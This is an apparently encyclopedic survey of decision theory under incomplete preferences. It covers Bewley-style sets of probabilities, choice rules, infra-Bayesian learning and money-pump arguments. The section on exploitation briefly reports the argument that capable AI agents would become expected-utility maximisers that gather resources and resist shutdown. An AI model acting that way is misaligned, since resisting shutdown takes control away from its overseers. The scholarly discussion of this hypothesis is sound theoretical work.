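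Bewley concedes that Ellsberg's experiment neither confirms nor contradicts this model, because if the agent cannot rank the bets, any choice between them is consistent with the theory. A rival model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler ranks bets by their lowest expected utility across the set. It predicts the usual choices, since 30/90 exceeds 1/90 and 60/90 exceeds 31/90, but it does so by making preferences complete again.

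Bewley's evidence comes from bets and insurance contracts that people turn down. If two people each assign a single probability to an event and the two probabilities differ, there are always stakes at which both would bet. Yet people disagree constantly and seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks. In Bewley's model, agents have sets of probabilities, so two of them bet on an event only if the lowest probability that one assigns to it exceeds the highest that the other assigns. Such an agent facing the urn would pay at most about 1 cent for a ticket worth $1 if the ball is black, and would sell the ticket only for about 66 cents or more. Part of this prediction depends on the extra assumption that an agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers an alternative.

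When there are only two states, the highest and lowest probabilities of each event determine all the agent's preferences. With three or more states, two sets of probabilities can share these extremes but lead to different rankings of acts, because the boundary of a set can be curved. Measuring such beliefs therefore takes more than buying and selling prices for bets on single events.

### Beliefs and tastes together

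The real pupil was unsure both about the journey through Spain and about what he owed his mother. In 1995, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane studied sets of probability–utility pairs for such agents. The agent ranks one act above another only if the first has higher expected utility according to every pair. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) gives two sets of axioms for this general form, and new axioms for the special cases in which only beliefs or only tastes are imprecise.

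Sets of probability–utility pairs are harder to work with than sets in which only the probabilities or only the utilities vary. Adding averages of its members to a set of utility functions doesn't change the preferences the set represents, but averaging the expected utilities from two probability–utility pairs usually doesn't give the expected utilities of any single pair. Suppose the prizes are a concert ticket and a theatre ticket, and the state is whether the government wins an election.

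- Pair 1 gives the government a 90% chance of winning and values the concert at 1 and the theatre at 0.
- Pair 2 gives it a 10% chance and values the concert at 0 and the theatre at 1.

Averaging the two evaluations gives a concert a weight of 0.45 and a play 0.05 if the government wins, and the reverse if it loses. The averaged evaluation therefore ranks concerts above plays after a win and below them after a defeat, although neither pair makes the value of a night out depend on politics.

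Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that removing completeness from the standard framework yields a convex set of evaluations, many of which may let the value of a prize depend on the state. To get a set made up entirely of probability–utility pairs, Nau had to strengthen the axiom that rules out such dependence. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, explains that the agent's overall preference may treat all states alike even when the individual evaluations behind it do not, because it includes only the comparisons on which they all agree. Duarte finds the same problem when outcomes are quantum effects, and adds a similar condition on the individual evaluations.

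### Giving up transitivity as well

In 2011 Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied a weaker rule than unanimity, under which f ≽ g if at least one probability function in the set gives f an expected utility at least as high as g's. These "justifiable" preferences are complete, but they can violate transitivity. In Ellsberg's urn, $100 on red is at least as good as $100 on black if there are few black balls, and $100 on black is at least as good as $101 on red if there are many, so the agent accepts both comparisons. Transitivity would then require $100 on red to be at least as good as $101 on red, but no probability function gives it as high an expected utility.

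Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, examine a family that includes both rules. They picture an agent with several "selves", each with its own set of probability functions. Each self applies Bewley's unanimity test, and the agent accepts f ≽ g if at least one self does. In symbols, f ≽ g exactly when

max over selves of min over P in that self's set of [EU_P(f) − EU_P(g)] ≥ 0.

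These "generalised Bewley preferences" may violate completeness and transitivity at once. For example, an agent with two selves might face two of Ellsberg's urns. The first self believes that urn 1 holds between 10 and 20 black balls, and the second believes it holds between 40 and 50. Both believe that urn 2 could hold any number of black balls from 1 to 59. Neither self can rank red against black in urn 2, so the agent can't either, and completeness fails. In urn 1, the first self prefers $100 on red to $100 on black, and the second prefers $100 on black to $101 on red. The agent accepts both rankings, so transitivity would require it to prefer $100 on red to $101 on red. It doesn't, because neither self ranks $100 on red as high as $101 on red.

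Preferences of this kind are complete exactly when there is no comparison on which every self is internally divided, as every self is on red against black in urn 2. Requiring full transitivity leads back to Bewley's original model, so Nakamura and Yanagita propose a weaker condition: if x ≽ f and f ≽ y, where x and y are outcomes without uncertainty, then x ≽ y. This condition holds exactly when every two selves share at least one probability function. The selves in urn 1 share none, so the condition fails there. If utility is proportional to money, the agent ranks a certain $25 at least as high as the $100 bet on black, and that bet at least as high as a certain $40, even though it prefers $40 to $25.

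Changing the procedure can also restore the axioms. Alongside the original test, the agent can run a mirror test, which f passes if every self has at least one probability function that ranks f at least as high as g. Accepting f ≽ g when either test succeeds guarantees completeness, while requiring both to succeed guarantees the weaker form of transitivity. Averaging the two tests' scores guarantees both properties, and if there are only two states, the result is ordinary expected utility. All these models assume that the agent can rank every pair of lotteries with known probabilities, so they do not cover the student's conflict of values. Leonetti's parallel result for that case represents preferences over lotteries by several sets of utility functions and requires neither completeness nor transitivity.

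### Independence against Negative Dominance

The student preferred a lottery between A and B to C, although he preferred neither A nor B to C. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that forbids this. The axiom requires that an agent who strictly prefers lottery X to lottery Y also strictly prefers some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. It can conflict with independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries equally with a third never changes their ranking.

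In Lederman's example, a consumer likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. The trade (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer cannot rank either (4, −2) or (−2, 4) against (0, 0), which means no change. An even chance of the two trades yields (1, 1) on average, which the consumer prefers to (0, 0). Someone who values lotteries by their average contents must therefore prefer the gamble to no change. But the gamble always results in one of the two trades, and the consumer prefers neither of them to no change.

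This first clash depends on the consumer valuing every lottery by its average. But independence leads to a conflict even if we assume only that the consumer values a lottery by its average when one kind of fruit is at stake.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as no change. The same holds for oranges.
2. By independence, an even mixture of these two gambles is also as good as no change. It has four equally likely outcomes: (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
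3. Add four oranges to the second outcome and four apples to the last, giving (−4, 4) and (4, −4). More fruit is better, so by independence the improved lottery is better than no change.
4. Regroup the outcomes. An even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) varies only in apples and is as good as (−2, 4). An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) varies only in oranges and is as good as (4, −2).
5. By independence, an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is therefore better than no change. Negative Dominance forbids this preference.

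Weakening the assumptions about the consumer does little to avoid the clash. Lederman proves versions of the result for people who dislike risk or value each additional apple less, provided that every gamble in one fruit has a sure equivalent. The result also holds if the consumer accepts some trades between apples and oranges, as long as suitable trades in both directions remain unranked. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti had studied preferences whose gaps have a convex shape, which avoids the clash, but a consumer who treats the two fruits alike cannot have gaps of that shape.

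A counterexample to a related but stronger principle does not refute Negative Dominance. The stronger principle forbids a preference between two options whenever the agent cannot rank their outcomes in any of the possible states. Suppose one ticket gives the student A+ if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, while another gives B on heads and A on tails. He cannot rank the results on heads or on tails, but the first ticket is plainly better, since it offers the same chance of B and replaces A with A+. Caspar Hare described this kind of conflict in 2010. Negative Dominance allows the preference because the student prefers one possible outcome of the first ticket, A+, to one possible outcome of the second, A.

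When preferences are complete, Negative Dominance reduces to the undisputed rule that Y is at least as good as X if every outcome of Y is at least as good as every outcome of X. Defenders of averaging can point out that a consumer who takes the fruit gamble a hundred times has a more than 99% chance of gaining both apples and oranges overall. However, Negative Dominance permits accepting the whole series, since many of its possible results are better than no change. Repetition therefore does not settle whether to accept a single toss.

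Theorists who represent preferences by sets of utility functions keep independence and have to give up Negative Dominance for a consumer like this one. They could keep both by including every utility function that never falls as the amount of fruit rises. But an even chance of four apples or none would then be incomparable with any sure quantity in between, so the consumer would no longer value even simple gambles in the ordinary way.

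Lederman explores giving up independence instead, and proves that a theory with Negative Dominance is consistent. Under this theory, an agent values a lottery by its average only if the agent can rank all its possible outcomes against one another. The consumer can rank the outcomes of an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2), so the lottery is worth its average, (1, 1), and the consumer takes it. An even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) has the same average, but the consumer can't rank its outcomes, and the lottery is left unranked against no change. The agent also prefers one lottery to another if it improves some of the other's outcomes and worsens none.

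Independence then fails at steps 2 and 5 of the argument, although a failure at either step would have been enough to block it. The usual defence of Allais's choices does not explain these failures, because mixing the gambles does not remove a guaranteed prize. Lederman has also found no simple utility formula for the theory, whereas its rivals need only a set of functions and a unanimity rule. Some philosophers, including Johan Gustafsson, argue on other grounds that incomplete preferences are irrational, and they could treat the conflict as further evidence against such preferences.

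## Rules for choosing when the ranking is incomplete

Sartre's student prefers A+ to A, but he cannot rank A+, B and C against one another, so his preferences do not yet determine his choice. He needs a choice rule, which specifies the options an agent may take given its preferences. The table repeats each option's values under his two utility functions and adds the information that four common rules use.

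| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Does another option beat it? | Is it best under some weighting? | Lowest value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: join the Free French | 10 | 3 | Yes, A+ | No | 3 | 30 |
| A+: join, in a slightly more useful post | 11 | 4 | No | Yes | 4 | 44 |
| B: stay with his mother | 5 | 8 | No | Yes | 5 | 40 |
| C: work for the Resistance near home | 6 | 6 | No | No | 6 | 36 |

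### Unbeaten options and best options

Maximality permits every option that no other option beats. A+ beats A under both functions, so A is not permitted, and the student may choose any of the other three.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi thought that an agent with unresolved conflicts recognises several rankings of its options as permissible. Under his rule, the agent may take an option only if it comes first in at least one of these rankings. Suppose the student regards every weighted average wu₁ + (1−w)u₂, with w between 0 and 1, as permissible. Then A+ is worth 4 + 7w, B is worth 8 − 3w, and C is always worth 6. B comes first when w is below 0.4, A+ comes first when w is above 0.4, and they tie at 6.8 when w is exactly 0.4. C never comes first, so Levi's rule forbids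 it.

C is maximal because it does better than A+ under u₂ (6 against 4) and better than B under u₁ (6 against 5). It is not E-admissible, because no single weighting makes it at least as good as both. Under every weighting, A+ or B is better than C, but which of them is better than C depends on the weighting. In *Archimedean Choice Functions*, De Bock (2020) builds an axiomatic theory on judgements of this kind, where an agent holds that a set contains at least one desirable option without having to say which. Comparisons between pairs of options cannot express such a judgement. De Bock works with sets of probability functions and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a pattern of choices to follow each rule. Every E-admissible option is also maximal, but the two rules always agree only if the set of probability functions has a single member.

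E-admissibility can also permit different choices to two agents with identical preferences. Suppose C were worth 7 under both functions. If the student's set contains only u₁ and u₂, C is not E-admissible, because A+ is worth 11 under u₁ and B is worth 8 under u₂. Adding the weighted averages of u₁ and u₂ to the set leaves his preferences unchanged but makes C E-admissible, because C ranks first when w is between 1/3 and 3/7. Maximality avoids this problem because it depends only on the preferences.

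Someone torn between his country and his mother may well find a compromise like C attractive. One argument against C is that he would reject it once he settled the conflict, whichever way he settled it. Another is that the student prefers some lotteries between joining and staying to C. If he is willing to choose by one of them, maximality also rules out C. A defender of Lederman's Negative Dominance would reject this second argument, because the student prefers neither A+ nor B to C.

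Both rules can permit several options. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that this paralyses decision-making. The encyclopedia's reply is that people use sets of probabilities precisely because they want to represent options that an agent cannot compare. That is a good defence of the sets as a description of the agent's attitudes, but an agent that has to act still needs a way to choose among the permitted options.

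### Keeping the status quo

Under the inertia rule, an agent keeps what it has unless every function in the set ranks an alternative higher. Bewley's explanation of refused bets relies partly on this assumption. The student lives with his mother, so he stays with her. If he had already taken the more useful post with the Free French, or begun working for the local Resistance, he would continue with that instead, even though his preferences would be the same.

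An agent that follows inertia cannot go round in a circle, because each move it accepts raises the value of its position under every function. The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed inertia as a model of agents in general in the essay *Why Subagents?*, and a sequel, *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrates the idea with an example. John and David share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy less than either and David likes it more than either. The pair will therefore swap mushroom for pepperoni, but they will not swap anchovy for either topping, or either topping for anchovy. Anchovy is incomparable with both, so no utility function over toppings describes the pair.

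Wentworth proposes treating a single agent with such preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. When there are finitely many options and no risk, such a committee can represent any transitive preference without cycles. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension of the preference. It is two in the pizza example. The multi-utility theorem of 2004 is the counterpart of the representation result for lotteries.

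The committee model can also represent path-dependent preferences, which vary with how the agent reached its current position. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. We can split "New York" into two states, one for each route. She can never trade one of these states for the other, so she needs no preference between them, and the apparent contradiction becomes a gap in her preferences. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, whose hidden state is the distribution of wealth among its traders. The market's prices and portfolios depend on that distribution. Each trader may maximise a utility function even if the market does not.

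Inertia gives no answer when there is no status quo. John and David can keep whatever pizza they have, but if they have none and must order either mushroom or anchovy, their vetoes do not settle the choice. A good fit between a committee and an agent's preferences is also no evidence that the agent contains separate parts, since almost any orderly set of preferences fits some committee. In the sequel, Wentworth gave up the view that such committees are stable, arguing that members could do better by signing contracts with one another.

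### Bargaining between values

A bargaining rule treats the utility functions as parties that must reach an agreement. The best-known, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they get if they fail to agree, called the fallback. Suppose the student's fallback is internment in the Spanish camp, worth 0 under both functions. The product is then 44 for A+, 40 for B and 36 for C. But an even coin toss between A+ and B is worth 8 under u₁ and 6 under u₂, so its product is 48. The best lottery gives A+ a 7/12 chance and B a 5/12 chance, for a product of about 48.2.

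This preference for the coin toss violates independence. The product rule ranks A+ above B. An equal mixture of A+ with itself is just A+, and an equal mixture of B with A+ is the coin toss, so independence requires A+ to rank above the coin toss, but the rule ranks it below. An expected utility maximiser never values a lottery above its best prize.

Doubling u₂ doubles every product, so the units of the two functions do not affect the result. The result does depend on the fallback. If the student would end up with C whenever he failed to decide, the best lottery would give A+ only a 1/3 chance.

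The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's work on geometric rationality develops the same idea. It combines values with a geometric average, which multiplies them, instead of the arithmetic average used in expected utility theory, which adds them. Ranking options by the product of two values gives the same order as ranking them by their geometric average. If one party gets nothing, the product is zero, even if the sum is high. Garrabrant rejects independence because he thinks rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through prior agreements, or even hypothetical ones. On this view, it matters that the student gave both of his commitments a chance, even though he ends up with only A+ or B.

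Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, builds on this work in his theory of coalitional agency (2025), which describes agents as coalitions of competing and cooperating subagents. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to its amount, and merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the higher weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent does not care who gets it, so the smallest bribe could decide. The product rule gives each of them half.

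Ngo wants coalitions to use procedures in which members cannot gain by cheating, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. In the theory's current outline, subagents settle their beliefs through a prediction market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers bargaining over how to make joint decisions would often converge on something like this. The conjecture is unproven, and Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative.

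Critics have defended the weighted sum by arguing that if Alice and Bob really value cake in proportion to its amount, they should be happy to give it all to whoever is cheaper to supply, because both expect more cake this way before they know who that will be. Ngo answers that such a deal rewards each of them for exaggerating their costs and gives the loser a strong reason to break it.

A more general objection is that a bargain also maximises some weighted sum if no party can do better without another doing worse. In the student's case, setting w = 0.4 makes A+, B and every lottery between them worth 6.8, so a utility maximiser with that weighting could also choose the 7/12 lottery. But it would be indifferent between that lottery and A+ for certain, so its utility function does not explain why the lottery is the fair choice.

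Coalitions may also be unstable. The subagents could pick a leader at random and obey it from then on, which would turn the coalition back into an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Ngo replies that a random leader is far from the best arrangement available to everyone, and that although some democracies collapse into dictatorships, dictatorships tend to fall behind the countries that remain democratic. The first point holds only if good compromises are available. For the student, a random leader amounts to the even coin toss between A+ and B, which is almost as good as the best lottery. If C were worth 8.5 under u₁ and 7 under u₂, both subagents would prefer it to a random leader. The comparison with countries is suggestive at most, since nobody has shown that subagents face similar pressures.

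### Guarding against the worst case

The worst-case rule ranks each option by its lowest value across the set. For the student, it selects C, whose lowest value is 6, although no weighting ranks C first. This answer depends on how we scale the two functions. If we double u₂, which changes none of his preferences, the lowest values become 8 for A+, 5 for B and 6 for C, and the rule selects A+. Maximality, E-admissibility over all weightings and the product rule give the same answers as before.

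The difficulty disappears when the gaps come from beliefs, because a single utility function then puts every expected value on the same scale. Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, for which they gave axioms in 1989, ranks each act f by

min over P in the set of Σ u(f(s))P(s).

An agent that follows this rule satisfies independence only for mixtures with an outcome that is the same in every state. In Ellsberg's urn, where 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, a bet on black alone or yellow alone has a worst-case chance of winning of 1/90. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the two bets, its chance of winning is 30/90 however many black balls there are. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to either bet, just as the student did under the product rule.

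Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the rules using an example in which an agent must choose one of six bets on a coin toss. The probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Range of expected payoffs | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Maximality, E-admissibility |
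| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None of these |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximality, worst case |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | None of these |

Like C, bet 5 has the best guarantee, but at every probability of heads some other bet has a higher expected payoff. Bet 6 fails because bet 1 has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range. A more lenient rule, interval dominance, discards a bet only if its highest expected payoff is below another bet's lowest, so it keeps bet 6 and discards only bet 4.

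Under maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance, narrower beliefs can only remove options, but under the worst-case rule they can also add them. If the agent learns that the probability of heads is at least 40%, the guarantee of bet 3 rises to 2.40 and the rule switches from bet 5 to bet 3. Troffaes concludes that the worst-case rule suits an agent interested only in the most pessimistic solution.

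Caution can also settle choices that an agent cannot rank because they are too complex. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) models an agent that can put an exact value on a bet only if it has few different payoffs. Suppose the limit is two, and a bet pays 0, 6 or 9 with equal probability. The best two-payoff bet that never pays more than this one pays 0, 6 or 6, which averages 4. The least valuable one that never pays less pays 0, 9 or 9, which averages 6. The agent therefore cannot rank the original bet against a certain 5. A cautious agent values the bet at 4 and takes the certain 5, while a reckless one values it at 6 and takes the bet. In a market, such cautious agents save more than fully rational ones and put more of their savings into safe assets.

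### Infra-Bayesianism

The rules so far take the agent's set of beliefs as given. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds a theory of learning on the worst-case rule. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with hypotheses that each give exact probabilities for everything it might observe, and its strongest guarantees hold only if one of those hypotheses is true. This condition is hard to meet when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may lie outside it, in which case at least one of the players is wrong about the other.

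An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the environment unspecified. It consists of a set of probability functions, and the learner prepares for the worst of them. Kosoy and Pathak study this idea in a repeated game called a robust bandit:

1. Before the game starts, an adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis h\*, which assigns a set of probability functions h\*(x) to every action x.
2. In each round, the learner picks an action x.
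3. The adversary picks any probability function P from h\*(x). The learner observes an outcome drawn from P and collects the reward r.

The best guarantee available to someone who knew h\* is

V\* = max over x of min over P in h\*(x) of E_P[r].

The learner's regret after T rounds is TV\* minus its expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average expected reward is at least V\* in the limit. It then does about as well as someone who knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. The guarantee does not require the learner to earn more when the adversary's choices are less harmful than the worst case.

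*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves that regret can be limited to growth of about √T for a broad class of these games. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a wider setting that includes reinforcement learning with finitely many states. Neither paper gives an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a linear case, in which actions and outcomes are points in two balls and each hypothesis imposes linear constraints on the average outcome. The algorithm keeps a region of action–outcome pairs that its observations support. It plays the action with the best worst case inside that region and enlarges the region when the average outcome falls too far outside it.

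The first version of the algorithm waited a fixed number of rounds before each update, and its regret over T rounds grew like T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, then improved this to √T, which is optimal apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret over 10,000 rounds from about 464 to 100.

Finding the action with the best guarantee becomes NP-hard after small changes to the linear case, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, or the actions form a general polytope. Even an agent that knows the true hypothesis then has no efficient way to find that action, unless every problem in NP, a large class that includes many apparently hard problems, can be solved efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the action with the best guarantee is easy but learning is still hard.

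A worst-case agent must also be careful how it updates, or it may abandon its own plan. Suppose that in Ellsberg's urn the agent wins $100 if the ball is yellow, and if it is not yellow, the agent may bet on red or on black for the same prize. Planning to bet on black guarantees a 60/90 chance of winning overall, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 31/90, so the agent plans to bet on black. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions each probability function on this news, the chance of black could be as low as 1/31, while the chance of red is at least 30/89, so the agent bets on red instead.

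The infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal. For each probability function, the agent keeps a record of how likely the observation was and how much it could have expected from the possibilities now ruled out. If there are k black balls, the yellow balls contributed a (60−k)/90 chance of winning. A bet on black adds k/90, which gives a total of 60/90 for every k. A bet on red adds 30/90, which gives a total that could be as low as 31/90, so the agent sticks to black.

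*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first reinforcement learning agent that uses this update. The agent works on small problems in which the environment has no changing state. In one experiment, it chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. Both probabilities may change every round for unknown reasons. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would keep doing so even if the first kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an adversary could be making the first machine look attractive as a lure. The experiment is weak evidence against Bayesian agents, because a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior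 over the permitted probabilities would also play the second machine.

Agents that represent their beliefs with sets of probabilities generally risk failing to learn. If an agent's set includes every probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis, ordinary evidence doesn't narrow that range, a problem known as belief inertia. An infra-Bayesian agent can still learn which of its hypotheses is true, but it treats anything a hypothesis leaves unspecified as impossible to learn.

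Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues measures how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One machine gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 30%, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the 70% machine also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not use any estimate of how likely a risky world is. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret, measured against the best policy for the actual world, was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that correctly expected 99% of worlds to be risky did equally well. One that expected only 1% had a median regret of 609.6 and suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, equivalent to choosing the 30% machine 99 times with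 a regret of 0.4 each time. A Bayesian agent with accurate expectations had a median regret of 0.4.

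## Whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited

An agent with gaps in its ranking can make a series of permitted choices and still end up with something it likes less than what it had at the start. Many writers on advanced AI have concluded that very capable agents will not have such gaps. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that does not choose as if it maximised expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy.
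2. Sufficiently capable artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable artificial agents will choose as if they maximised expected utility.

According to *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro first suggested this argument in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Its supporters usually add that an expected utility maximiser would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. If the argument is sound, sets of utility functions may describe the preferences of people and simple machines, but not those of highly capable machines.

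### Money pumps for agents that look ahead

The usual support for premise 1 comes from money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a job candidate in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the better title outweighs $500. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more. By charging her $20 a swap, the dean can move her from the full professorship to the assistant one, then to the associate one, and then back to her original contract, leaving her $60 poorer.

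This pump fails if the candidate knows the dean's plan. She can see that the second swap would lead to the third, and so back to the full professorship, and she stops after the first. But the dean can ask for payment up front, and tell her in advance exactly what will happen:

1. She may pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the meeting, or go on.
2. She may take the associate professorship, or go on.
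3. She may take the assistant professorship, or keep the full one for free.

She reasons by backward induction, starting from the last choice. At step 3 she would take the assistant professorship. Step 2 is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and she would take the associate one. Step 1 is then a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, so she pays the $20. She could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer, but given her preferences, she would not refuse the later ones.

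### The pump for completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an example of an agent that cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if one of them comes with a dollar more or less. Suppose the agent starts with the egg, swaps it for the album, and then gives up the album and $1 to get the egg back. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but the agent has lost a dollar it could have kept by not trading.

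Nothing forces the agent to make these swaps, however. It could refuse either of them without acting against its preferences, and an exploiter who hopes for a dollar may just end up with an egg in place of an album. Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor way to exploit anyone and proposes a longer series of offers:

1. Pay $1, keep the egg and stop trading, or go on.
2. Pay $2, keep the egg and stop trading, or go on.
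3. Take the album and stop trading, or go on.
4. Take the album and pay $1, or keep the egg for free.

Suppose the agent is cautious and never goes on when doing so could leave it with something worse than the current offer and could not leave it with anything better. At step 4 it might choose either option. At step 3 it takes the album, because going on might lead to the album minus $1 and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album. Going on at step 2 would therefore lead to the album, so the agent is choosing between that and the egg minus $2, and might choose either. At step 1, going on might leave it with the egg minus $2 and could not give it anything it prefers to the egg minus $1, so it stops there and pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for free.

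This argument relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Without this principle, we could not assume that the agent might take the album minus $1 at step 4, right after refusing the album for free.

### What the other axioms owe to completeness

Gustafsson's case for transitivity uses completeness to rule out one kind of violation, in which an agent ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z but cannot rank X against Z. The remaining violations can be turned into cycles. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but is indifferent between Z and X. If we take a cent from X, the agent still prefers X to Y but now prefers Z to X, so its preferences are circular like the job candidate's.

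The money-pump argument for the standard independence axiom assumes both completeness and transitivity. The argument for continuity assumes all the other axioms, and even then Gustafsson describes it as only almost a money pump. It applies to someone who would pay a fixed sum, such as a cent, to remove any risk of a disaster, even a one-in-a-billion chance. That person does get the risk removed in return for the money.

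Two weaker requirements do not depend on completeness. The first rules out cycles of strict preference. The second is a weak form of independence, under which an agent that prefers X to Y must not prefer Y to X once each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. Many people who make Allais's choices violate this second requirement. They prefer L3, which pays $2,500 on tickets 2–34, to L4, which pays $2,400 on tickets 1–34. But if they learned that the ticket was one of the first 34, they would prefer L4's certain $2,400 to L3's gamble.

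When such a person holds L3, an exploiter can offer to make no further offers in return for a cent. If the person refuses and the ticket turns out to be among the first 34, the exploiter will offer $2,400 in exchange for the gamble. The person foresees accepting the $2,400, which would turn L3 into L4, and so pays the cent.

These weaker requirements are not enough to derive expected utility theory. If the money-pump argument for completeness fails, the derivation of the full theory from money pumps also fails.

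### Thornley's reply

In 2023 Thornley argued that no theorem establishes premise 1, although writers on AI had cited several "coherence theorems" to support it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms with expected utility but don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can suffer guaranteed losses by betting on beliefs that break the laws of probability, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem from statistics links undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments are money pumps, which depend on premises that someone can deny.

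Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences need not risk a loss, because it can adopt a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, the agent would refuse the egg minus $1, because it likes that less than the egg it gave up.

The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down X and now faces Y and Z. It would not have turned down X if it preferred X to both, so the policy allows at least one of the two. If the policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y, the agent cannot prefer Y to Z. Otherwise, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z, and so would not have turned down X.

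Thornley later added a forward-looking condition that the agent does not follow a plan if another available plan ends in something it prefers. In Gustafsson's longer pump, this condition rules out paying $1, because refusing every offer leaves the agent with the egg for free.

Gustafsson had considered a similar policy, under which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that the pump for completeness would be blocked if rationality required this policy, but he thinks it is rational to depart from such a plan. The agent's only reason to plan against taking the album minus $1 was that it could have the album for free. By step 4 it no longer can, so he thinks the lost opportunity is a sunk cost that should not affect its choice.

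This may be a good objection to a theory of what rationality requires, but it gives much less support to the argument about AI. To predict that capable agents will lose their gaps, we would have to show that they cannot or will not follow Thornley's policy, not just that departing from it would be rational. The policy is also easier to follow than the one the job candidate would need. To keep her full professorship for free, she would have to refuse the assistant professorship at step 3 although she prefers it. The agent with the egg only has to settle choices that its preferences leave open.

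### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this idea into a formal choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent discards every plan that it likes less than another available plan, along with any plan that it regards as equal to a discarded one. If several plans remain, it breaks the tie by picking one that none of the others beat at an earlier point.

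The guarantees depend on how the agent plans:

| How the agent plans | What Petersen proves |
|---|---|
| Judges each offer on its own | Nobody can force it into a loss when there is no uncertainty |
| Looks ahead and picks the best plan afresh at each step | It never follows a dominated plan, if the chance of an event does not depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
| Predicts its own later choices | It never follows a dominated plan among those it would actually carry out, even without that condition |

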